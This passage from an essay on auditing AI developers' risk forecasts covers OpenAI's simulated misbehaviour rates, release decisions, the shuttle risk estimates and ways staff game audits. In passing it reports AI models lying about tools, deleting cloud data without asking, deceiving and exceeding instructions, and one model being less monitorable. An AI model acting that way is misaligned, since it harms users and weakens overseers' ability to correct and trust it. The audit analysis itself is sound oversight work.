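Changes in use still affect how often models misbehave. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations. The variation is also a good reason to fix the observation window in advance, since a developer free to choose the week could often pick one that gave the result it wanted.

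The next model was a chance to test the improved simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, contained a second set of forecasts and called the method "still experimental". But in the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check those forecasts because it had since changed the simulation so much. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. A developer can avoid this problem by running the old version of the simulation alongside the new one, at least until the old forecasts have been scored.

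The GPT-5.6 card reports that simulations of GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations were off by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. This is evidence that the simulation had become realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast, because those conversations didn't exist before GPT-5.5's release.

### Simulating agents

The method is harder to apply to agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an untested model do this on real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. At first, when a model was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model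 had a copy of the original code, the original record, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI has roughly checked one forecast of this kind. Its simulations suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 in internal coding work. OpenAI's monitors then recorded increases "of similar magnitude" during actual internal use, though the card's account gives no error figure. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with Sol. An auditor could check that forecast too.

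### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, but they can run the same procedure on public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the main study, tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. The researchers had newer models write the final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private data.

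For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, estimates from simulations based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent private conversations. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an estimate that is off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 24 or 4 per 100,000. Predictions from WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use these estimates to notice a very large problem, but not to check a developer's claim that harassment has fallen by 10%.

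Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and OpenAI's grader relied on it to detect dishonesty. Without the reasoning, the average error for those behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew much more for some behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled when the grader had to judge whether a model was concealing its uncertainty.

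WildChat is also a poor guide to how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The forecast errors for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, a testing tool developed by Anthropic, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out bias. An outside group could repeat the comparison with a judge from another company.

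Only OpenAI could have calculated the 2.44 figure, because it depends on OpenAI's private measurements. The error for another company's models is unknown and could be larger, since WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models. Other developers could run the same check on their own data and publish the result.

### From misbehaviour rates to the release decision

The study's great strength as an audit is that OpenAI forecast specific numbers that could turn out to be wrong, and published them when they did. But OpenAI also chose the behaviours, ran the simulation, supplied the grader and measured the outcomes. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the true rate is 40 per 100,000 both times and the grader misses half the cases, OpenAI will forecast 20, measure 20 and appear to have been exactly right. Outside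 reviewers could test for this by grading a sample of the same replies themselves. The grader may also become less reliable as models change. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra's reasoning was less useful for working out what the model was doing.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A model that answers 100 million messages a day could do something that rare 500 times a day. The finding that GPT-5.4 showed no new kind of misbehaviour applies only to behaviour more common than about one reply in 35,000. It also assumes that the audit would notice any new behaviour occurring at least ten times in 700,000 replies. The only evidence for that assumption is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

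The study also counts behaviour without measuring the harm it causes. An extremist slogan and a workable recruitment plan each count as one case in the extremism rate, and the grader has no information about what the user did with either.

Williams and colleagues also did not score the decision to release GPT-5.4. The system card gives the rates OpenAI was forecasting at the time for the 11 kinds of forbidden content. Ten of these were lower than the rates OpenAI later measured, although the company had expected its other safeguards to make the actual rates lower than the forecasts. The comparison is imperfect because the measurements had changed. For example, the card implies a rate of 59.5 per 100,000 for sexual content from GPT-5.2, while the paper gives 88.7.

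OpenAI concluded from these forecasts that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour. After the release, hate became about twice as common, lying about tools three times as common, and extremism more than five times as common, though extremism was still rare. An auditor can't say whether OpenAI was wrong, because the card doesn't define "very significant".

In the card, OpenAI forecast 46.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, down from 55.9 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 63.4. If OpenAI had written down a limit before the release, readers could tell whether this error mattered to the release decision. With a limit of 60, for example, OpenAI would have been right to release the model based on the forecast, but the actual rate would have been over the limit.

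## Telling motivated estimates from honest error

Suppose a developer's released models cause twice as many serious incidents as its staff estimated. The staff may have lowered their estimates because they wanted the releases to go ahead. But bad luck, missing knowledge, or the way companies choose which models to release can produce the same result even if every estimate was honest.

An auditor can check for luck with the binomial calculation used for the twenty releases, but missing knowledge is harder to rule out. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares early risk estimates for complex machines with what happened later. The Reactor Safety Study, the first modern assessment of its kind, predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. There have been three in about 15,000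 years of operation, which is four times the predicted rate. If the prediction were right, the chance of three or more would be about 4%, and two of the accidents developed in ways the study hadn't modelled.

The gap between actual risk and the risk implied by known causes has varied widely between rocket designs. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimate that the Soviet Union's early Molniya and Soyuz rockets were about ten times as likely to fail as their known risks implied, and early Atlas rockets about three times. The Delta rocket, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, had almost no gap. An honest risk estimate for a new kind of AI system may therefore be several times too low, while one for a small update should be more accurate.

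### Why released models turn out riskier than estimated

A hypothetical developer assesses many models whose true risks of a serious incident centre on 1%. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the risks follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of the models have a true risk between 0.32% and 3.2%. The staff's estimates are honest, but each contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale, so they are often wrong by a factor of three. The developer releases a model if its estimated risk is 1% or less.

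1. The variance of the estimates is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so their standard deviation is 0.707.
2. The lower half of a normal distribution averages 0.798 standard deviations below the centre. The released models therefore have an average log estimate of −2 − (0.798 × 0.707) = −2.564, or 0.27%.
3. True differences and errors contribute equally to the spread of the estimates. On average, half of an estimate's distance from −2 is therefore real and half is error, which puts the average true log risk at −2.282, or 0.52%.
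4. The difference is 0.282, and 10 to the power 0.282 is 1.9.

The released models are about 1.9 times riskier than estimated, measured by the geometric mean, even though nobody wanted a low estimate. A model can pass because it is safe or because the staff underestimated its risk, so underestimated models are overrepresented among those that pass. An auditor would find about 2.1 times as many incidents as expected, because incident counts depend on the arithmetic mean, which the riskiest models raise.

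The *optimizer's curse* is that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if their estimates are unbiased (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). In an example from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, someone chooses between three equally good options, and the chosen one looks better than it is by an average of 85% of the standard deviation of the estimation errors. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a version of this problem in which people accept any option that passes a threshold, which is closer to a release rule.

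*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing happening to companies that launch product changes after testing them on some of their users. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product Development* (2019), Gary Summers estimated from simulations that drug companies also overvalue the drugs they advance to phase III, by 25% to 45%, even when their forecasts are unbiased. He is right that removing bias wouldn't end the disappointment, but drug companies' forecasts may still be biased.

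The correction is to move each estimate towards the average for comparable models. How far depends on how much of the spread in the estimates is real:

corrected log risk = *w* × log estimate + (1 − *w*) × average log risk,

where *w* is the variance of the true log risks divided by the variance of the log estimates. Here *w* is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or one half. An estimate of 0.1% becomes 0.32%, halfway to 1% on the log scale, and the released models' average of 0.27% becomes 0.52%, which is correct. If the company's limit were 0.5%, a model would need a raw estimate of 0.25% or less to pass.

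The formula requires the average risk of comparable models and the amount of noise in the estimates. Having two teams assess the same models separately can reveal some of the noise, but not the errors they share. The average is easier to manipulate. If the staff claim that comparable models have an average risk of 0.1%, the formula turns an estimate of 1% into 0.32%. The company should therefore set the average before it assesses the model.

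The size of the effect depends heavily on the noise:

| Typical error in an estimate | How much riskier released models are than estimated |
|---|---|
| A factor of 1.8 | 1.2 times |
| A factor of 3.2 | 1.9 times |
| A factor of 10 | 5.2 times |

A stricter limit also raises the ratio of true risk to estimated risk. If the company released only models with an estimated risk of 0.1% or less, those models would be 4.6 times as risky as estimated, but their true risk would average 0.22% instead of 0.52%. An auditor who ranked companies by this ratio would rank the more cautious one lower.

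Now suppose the staff want to release their models, so they halve every risk estimate. The company releases 66% of its models instead of 50%, and the released models turn out to be 3.1 times as risky as estimated instead of 1.9 times. But honest staff whose estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.6 would produce the same ratio of 3.1. An auditor therefore can't infer motive from the overall ratio and has to look at where and when the errors occur.

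### Six signs of motive

| Sign | Data needed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors lean one way | Estimates and measured outcomes for every release, and a measure of the noise | Selection, or one faulty test behind many estimates |
| Errors grow with the commercial stake or after a rival's launch | Expected revenue, promised dates and rivals' launch dates | Rushed staff run fewer tests, so their estimates are noisier |
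| Estimates fall as the launch nears, without new evidence | Every dated draft, alongside test results and changes to safeguards | Early drafts were deliberately cautious |
| The company changes a threshold after results arrive | Dated versions of the rules and the results | The results showed that the old threshold measured the wrong thing |
| Staff rerun unwelcome tests more often than welcome ones | A log of every run, including abandoned ones | Surprising results are more likely to come from a fault |
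| Insiders give lower estimates than disinterested assessors | Separate estimates from the same frozen file, made before the outcome | Insiders know things that aren't in the file |

In the worked example, 75% of the released models are riskier than estimated, so honest staff would be expected to underestimate the risk of 15 out of 20 releases. For estimates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in a single model, 50% underestimates is a better baseline, because the company didn't choose which behaviours the model would have.

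**Stake.** Suppose misbehaviour is four times as common as estimated in ten releases that followed a rival's launch, and twice as common in ten others. With the noise in the worked example, luck would produce a gap that large in that direction about 5% of the time. But if haste raised the typical error from a factor of three to a factor of seven, selection alone would double the ratio. The auditor should therefore check whether the rushed estimates were also more scattered. (Drug companies that paid managers for advancing projects provide the best evidence that a stake changes decisions, but they had no record of the managers' estimates.)

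Nobody should be able to predict which way an honest estimate will move. If the staff put the risk at 5% and think the next test is equally likely to lower that estimate to 2% or raise it, the higher figure has to be 8%, or the 5% was wrong. Across many models, the rises and falls should roughly cancel out. The auditor has to include delayed and withheld models, since the released ones are mostly those whose estimates fell. If the staff added safeguards between drafts, the risk itself may have fallen, so the auditor should compare drafts that assume the same safeguards.

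A company that changes its release thresholds because it has learned something should sometimes make release harder. If each change were equally likely to make release easier or harder, the chance of five in a row all making it easier would be about 3%.

A test might wrongly pass a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the staff rerun each failed test once and accept a pass, a dangerous model passes 36% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), even though nobody has falsified anything. Rerunning passes and failures equally often avoids this problem, provided the staff keep every result.

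If insiders give lower risk estimates than outside assessors because they know more, their estimates should also be more accurate. The auditor can test this by scoring both sets of estimates against the outcomes, after allowing for selection. The outside assessors may also have motives, such as wanting to seem rigorous.

If an auditor runs all six tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, assuming the tests are independent. A single positive result is therefore weak grounds for an accusation, though several that point to the same releases would be more serious.

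### The space shuttle estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000.

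The shuttle's record shows that management's estimate was badly wrong. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 22% by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by management's. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of that would have been roughly one in a million.

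Missing knowledge explains only a little of the error. Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk of the early flights, and found that it barely improved over the first 25. The risk was about 1 in 12 on the first flight, so even the engineers' estimate was about eight times too low. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett calculate that a detailed assessment just before Challenger would have found a fifth of the true risk. That implies an honest estimate of about 1 in 60, and management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was more than 1,600 times lower. These estimates rely on hindsight, but they would have to be enormously wrong for management's figure to be defensible.

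Feynman suggested two reasons for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, or its managers may have sincerely believed the number because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

There is decent evidence of motive in one case of NASA risk estimation. Harry Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes an early study that found a launch failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel rocket boosters. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 instead. The Air Force criticised the study for disregarding its data and assigning risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction".

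Several of the signs in the table were present too. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

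NASA also changed its criteria after seeing results. It originally wanted test engines to run for twice the time it was certifying. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the safety factor of two. Officials later argued that a cracked blade didn't count as a failure unless it broke completely. Feynman noted that Challenger was due to fly with an engine very close to the limit. He also acknowledged that cracks might be only a maintenance problem, and the main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

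At a congressional hearing reported in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, described one failure in 100,000 uses of the boosters as a "design objective". If the figure was a target rather than a forecast, people may have been comparing different things. But *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that NASA told its risk analysts to use its experts' opinions as data, and that the experts gave 1 in 100,000 as the chance of a booster failure without any formal analysis to support it.

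Silveira also objected that historical failure rates ignored improvements in rocket design. The objection is partly reasonable. Feynman also thought that the record of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights overstated the risk for mature rockets. He thought special care might reduce that risk to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Before the accident, a federal safety panel had estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000 from the record of 1,903 launches, and could not persuade NASA to accept even that.

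The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch and concluded, in Jones's summary, that the cause was mistakes, not misconduct. Managers who seemed to have broken the rules had sincerely believed they were following them, and hindsight had biased the commission against them. Sincerity is a good defence against a charge of lying but a weaker one against a charge of motivated estimation, because an interest can shift an estimate without the estimator realising it. If an organisation needs to fly often and welcomes reassuring arguments, its managers can come to believe them.

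In the shuttle case, a group under pressure to fly made an estimate that no fair reading of the record could support. The case doesn't isolate the effect of motive, because managers and engineers differed in what they knew as well as in what they wanted. The pressure also didn't affect every group in the same way. Feynman praised the group that checked the shuttle's software, whose independent testers tried to find fault with it, and he saw no sign of slipping standards there.

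### What AI companies' records show

AI companies publish little of the data these tests need. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is suggestive in places, and some of it favours the developers.

The five largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were all too low, the more worrying direction. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, this would happen only about 3% of the time. But they probably weren't independent, since a single fault in the simulation could lower several forecasts at once. The forecasts also came from a fixed procedure, which leaves less room for wishful thinking than a verbal rating does, and OpenAI's researchers disclosed the mistakes that had made their method look better.

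Anthropic's correction of its training speed-up scores counts in its favour, because the new scores made the models look more capable, and so more dangerous. But it was easy to be honest here, since the correction probably didn't affect any decision. OpenAI gave good trial results more weight than testers' unease when it launched the GPT-4o update. That could reflect motivated judgment, but it could also reflect an ordinary preference for numbers over vague impressions.

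The change in OpenAI's rules looks more suspicious at first, because the company declared its original safety framework obsolete shortly before it released Astra. But its explanation, that the framework predated models that could hack on their own, is plausible. OpenAI was also tightening its monitoring and containment at the time, so the changes didn't all make release easier. An auditor could test the explanation by applying the old rules to Astra and the new ones to earlier models.

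OpenAI also refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, although it had planned a launch, so an unwelcome result can stop a release there. The refusal is weaker evidence about the estimates for models OpenAI did release, because even a company with biased estimates will hold back a model that does badly enough.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a comparison between insiders and outsiders. METR found fault with some of Anthropic's arguments but mostly agreed that the risks were low. This is only mild evidence against a large bias in the ratings, because METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning rather than making its own estimate from the same file. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. A small gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings could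 therefore partly reflect which reviews took place and what the reviewers could publish.

Kai Chen said OpenAI's 2026 incidents happened because the models' abilities had grown faster than the company expected. That is a claim of honest error, and an auditor with access to the company's documents could check it. If it is right, OpenAI should also have underestimated those abilities where a high forecast was harmless or welcome, such as in product plans. The explanation would look weak if the product plans were accurate and only the risk assessments were too low.

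### Estimates that are too high

During the Apollo programme, NASA had the opposite problem. One assessment put the chance of success below 5%, and according to Jones, the agency's head stopped such assessments because he feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Six crews then landed on the Moon, and no Apollo astronauts died in space.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon blame the Apollo error on analysts who used deliberately cautious figures for each part of the spacecraft. If ten parts each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10%. If the analysts put each at 5% to be safe, that chance rises to about 40%. This kind of error requires no motive, but the bad forecasts helped turn NASA against numerical risk analysis. Jones calls this rejection the fundamental cause of the shuttle disasters. That seems too strong, given how many other decisions came between,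 but the rejection did leave the shuttle's managers without a risk estimate they trusted when they needed one.

AI developers may have reasons to inflate their risk estimates. A high rating protects the staff from blame if something goes wrong, and makes the company look careful. It can also serve as an advertisement, because customers may think a model that can break into well-protected networks is worth paying for. A company may even exaggerate what a model can do while understating the chance that its safeguards will fail.

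How much a developer loses by rating a model as dangerous is a useful clue to its motives. A developer that calls a model dangerous and releases it the same week, as OpenAI did with Astra, gives up little and may attract customers. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it lost a planned launch, and the faults it described, deception and exceeding instructions, were unlikely to attract buyers. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI inflated the Astra rating. Outside testers could check the rating by trying to reproduce the hacking ability OpenAI described, and an auditor could compare the risk assessment with what sales staff were telling customers about the same ability.

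Selection also makes inflation hard to prove. In the worked example, the staff are honest, yet the models the company withholds have an average estimated risk of 3.7% and an average true risk of 1.9%. So finding that a withheld model was half as dangerous as its developer thought would not be evidence that anyone had exaggerated.

Developers could remove some of the doubt by recording a best guess and a cautious upper limit as separate numbers, so that readers don't have to work out which one a rating such as Anthropic's "low" represents. An auditor could then score the best guesses for calibration and check how often the true rates exceeded the limits. If a developer says it is 95% confident in its limits and none of 100 measured rates comes close to them, it has been setting them too high.

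## Making the results count without inviting gaming

An audit is of little use if the staff assessing the next model can ignore it. A developer should use the results to correct new estimates and widen its safety margin, and should decide in advance who must respond to the findings and when the next review will happen. But people have more reason to distort estimates that have consequences, and the rules have to account for that.

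### Correcting the next estimate

Suppose a developer's staff estimated a 5% risk of serious failure for each of twenty releases, so they expected one failure in total, but there were four. They now estimate a 2% risk for a new model, and the company releases a model only if the risk is below 5%.

The full correction multiplies the new estimate by four, which gives 8%, so the company withholds the model. But four failures are too few to estimate the multiplier precisely, and the right value could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 8.7.

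A partial correction allows for the small sample by adding the real record to an imaginary earlier one, which represents what the company would have assumed without an audit. If it would have trusted its staff's estimates, the imaginary record might contain two failures where the staff expected two. Then

multiplier = (imaginary failures + real failures) ÷ (imaginary expected + real expected) = (2 + 4) ÷ (2 + 1) = 2.

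The estimate for the new model rises to 4%, and the company can release it.

Trusting the estimates is too generous, though. In the earlier example, selection alone gave honest staff about twice as many incidents as they expected. An imaginary record with four failures where the staff expected two would reflect that. (If the staff had already corrected their old estimates for selection, two failures would be the right starting point.)

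| Correction | Multiplier | The 2% estimate becomes | Decision under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% | Release |
| Partial, starting from accurate estimates | 2 | 4% | Release |
| Partial, allowing for selection | 2.67 | 5.3% | Withhold |
| Full | 4 | 8% | Withhold |

The decision depends on the starting assumption, so the company should set it before the audit, when nobody knows which assumption would help a launch. The assumption matters less as the record grows. If there were 40 failures in 200 releases and the staff had expected ten, the two partial multipliers would be 3.5 and 3.7. Failures with a common cause count for less. If all four failures came from one flaw in a family of four models, the auditor has seen one flaw where the estimates implied 0.25, and the multiplier that allows for selection falls to 2.2.

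With only twenty releases, the partial correction gives a better estimate of the risk. But releasing a dangerous model is usually a worse mistake than delaying a safe one, so a company should require more than a best guess below its limit. It could require a 90% chance that the true risk is below 5%. Suppose the company allows for selection and its uncertainty about the multiplier follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for rates of this kind. There is then a 10% chance that the right multiplier is above 3.9, which makes the cautious estimate of the new model's risk 7.8%, nearly the same as the full correction gives.

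Under that rule, a model needs a raw estimate below about 1.3% to pass. If the developer had one past failure instead of four, the threshold would be about 1.9%, so a developer with a better record can release models with somewhat higher raw estimates.

If a model fails, the company can strengthen the safeguards before release, as OpenAI did with Astra, rather than shelve the model. The staff would then make a new estimate that included the safeguards, and the company would correct that one too, since people can be as wrong about safeguards as about models.

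OpenAI has also used a cruder margin. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that in December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. A company can set a margin like that without a record of its past errors, but the margin doesn't adjust if such a record exists. If a company gives every model the same rating, nobody can check whether its staff can tell the dangerous models from the safe ones.

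### Who answers the findings, and when

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could keep all these promises and still release its next model before anyone had read the auditors' findings.

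An independent board committee is still better placed to answer an audit than the chief executive, who may have approved the releases in question. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards and executives receive the full, unredacted report even when the public gets a summary. The committee should answer each finding in writing, either accepting it and naming a change, a person and a date, or rejecting it with reasons. If the auditor finds that safeguards failed in four of eight attacks, when staff had expected one in five to succeed, the committee might reply that three of the four successful attacks got through a filter the company has since replaced. That is a good answer, and the next auditor can check it.

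The company's answers to the findings should go in the file for its next release decision, and it shouldn't approve a release while any finding is unanswered. The answers could also be used earlier, during training. OpenAI has said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. That documentation could include a record of past errors.

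Releases come faster than audits can follow. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 the month after Astra, but a 180-day observation window for Astra would not close until about the beginning of March 2027. The committee therefore needs an interim count of incidents at every release decision, as well as a full review every six months. The date of each full review should be fixed at the previous one, so that a company can't put it off after a bad quarter. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after serious incidents and major releases, and would have an audit's conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

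### What people gain from a release

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At that value, if news of a delayed release lowers the share price by 1%, shareholders lose about $17.5 billion, including any staff who hold shares. Caution can also reduce revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. This is his own account, and he gives no figures.

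Competition gives developers more to lose by waiting. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. Amodei thinks competition can also help. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. A published audit could work the same way, but the evidence for this effect so far is mainly Amodei's own account, and his strategy depends on the effect being real.

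The people who estimate a model's risks usually work for the people who want to launch it. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives decide whether to accept the risk estimators' conclusions. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Employees who knew what releasing the most advanced models would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These sources are anonymous, and worried staff are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. Their fears also concern decisions executives haven't yet made. But staff who expect executives to put profits first may doubt that a high risk estimate will affect the decision.

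The rewards also come early. Someone who gets a bonus in December for Astra's September launch will have the money months before the observation window closes. The company could hold back part of the bonus until then, but it would be paying people not to find incidents. It is simpler not to pay launch bonuses to anyone who estimates risk, and the drug companies' experience of paying managers for advancing projects supports this. The risk estimators' shares in the company would still give them an interest in the launch.

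Developers can still delay. eWeek reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run in August 2026, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it moved resources towards safety. The following month OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1, though according to Ray it confirmed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* had broken the story. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. OpenAI's August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

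It is hard to know how much developers give up through these delays. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving to the next stage as usual. An auditor could settle that by looking at the training schedule from before the decision. If pretraining was due to start in November and the computers were free, the delay was real.

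### How scored people respond

People will adapt to any audit that affects their launches or careers, and every countermeasure costs something.

| Response | Example | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "Serious misuse is unlikely" | Require a number, and score a vague phrase at whichever plausible reading does worse | Numbers can look more precise than the evidence behind them |
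| Padded estimates | Staff who believe the risk is 2% write 4.9% | Score overestimates as well as underestimates, and look for estimates bunched just under the limit | Takes many releases, and bunching can be innocent |
| Avoiding measurable claims | A report forecasts rude replies but not break-ins | Require the same list of forecasts for every release, and publish the share of claims nobody could score | A standard list misses risks peculiar to a new model |
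| Narrow definitions of failure | Only damage above $1 billion counts | Let outsiders write the definitions, and count near misses | More cases to judge and more disputes |
| Weaker monitoring | The company stops checking accounts it considers safe | Plant known cases to measure detection, and assume the worst the logs allow | Computing and staff time |

Padding is hard to catch by counting failures. Even if 4.9% were the right estimate for every model, there would be a 37% chance of no failures in twenty releases, so a clean record wouldn't show that staff had padded their estimates. Proper scoring rules do penalise padding, but here by less than 0.001 on the Brier score, which is too little to deter someone who fears blame.

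Bunching just below the 5% limit may show up sooner. If nine of twenty estimates fall between 4% and 5% and none between 5% and 6%, staff may be raising low estimates or lowering high ones. Or they may be adding safeguards until each model just passes, which is what the limit is for. The dated drafts should show which, because if staff are adding safeguards, a new one will come before each drop in the estimate.

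Correcting estimates also tempts staff to lower them in advance. If staff know that the company will multiply their figure by 2.67, they can write 0.75% when they believe the risk is 2%, and the correction takes the figure back to 2%. At the next audit, auditors would find more failures for each one predicted and the company would raise the multiplier, but perhaps only after another twenty releases. A second team with no stake in the launch could estimate the risk from the same file, and a large gap between the two figures would be a reason to look closer. This doubles the work, and the second team will know the model less well.

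The most promising countermeasure to weak monitoring is to count missing records against the developer. An experiment by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, suggests how much this could matter. They ran an AI agent in an isolated environment and used its logs to work out how much harm would remain if a stricter safety check stopped the agent at its first suspicious step. When the log recorded that harm had occurred but not at which step, they couldn't tell whether the check would have stopped the agent in time, so the highest level of harm consistent with the log was up to 2.5 times as high as with full records. An auditor who scored developers on that highest level would give them a reason to keep better logs, though the experiment didn't test whether companies would respond that way. The rule would also be hard on small developers that can't afford much monitoring.

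A developer can also avoid a public record by keeping its models internal. According to Mills, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to do this with future frontier models. There may be good safety reasons for it, but an audit that counted only public releases would miss the most dangerous models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal deployments therefore need the same forecasts and scoring as public releases.

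Companies may try to influence the audit. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and they want auditors to choose their own measures and protect their criteria from gaming. If the criteria are secret, a company has to accept that it may fail a test it couldn't prepare for. The auditor can still fix the criteria in advance by writing them down before the release, publishing only a hash of the text, and revealing the text afterwards.

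### Individuals, teams and blame

Scoring individuals shows a company who its best forecasters are, so it can give their estimates more weight. A team score hides this, and it also hides the influence of a senior person who talks everyone else into a low number.

Individuals often assess different models, and those who assess safer ones tend to get better Brier scores. An engineer who takes on models with a 20% chance of failure will score about sixteen times worse on average than an equally good colleague whose models have a 1% chance, so next year she may ask for safer models.

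A prize for the best score would do more damage. If twenty models each carry a 2% risk of failure, there is a 67% chance that none of them fails. In that case, an engineer who forecast 0% for every model gets a perfect score and beats a colleague who honestly forecast 2%. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if people aim for the best average score, whereas people competing for a prize aim to come first.

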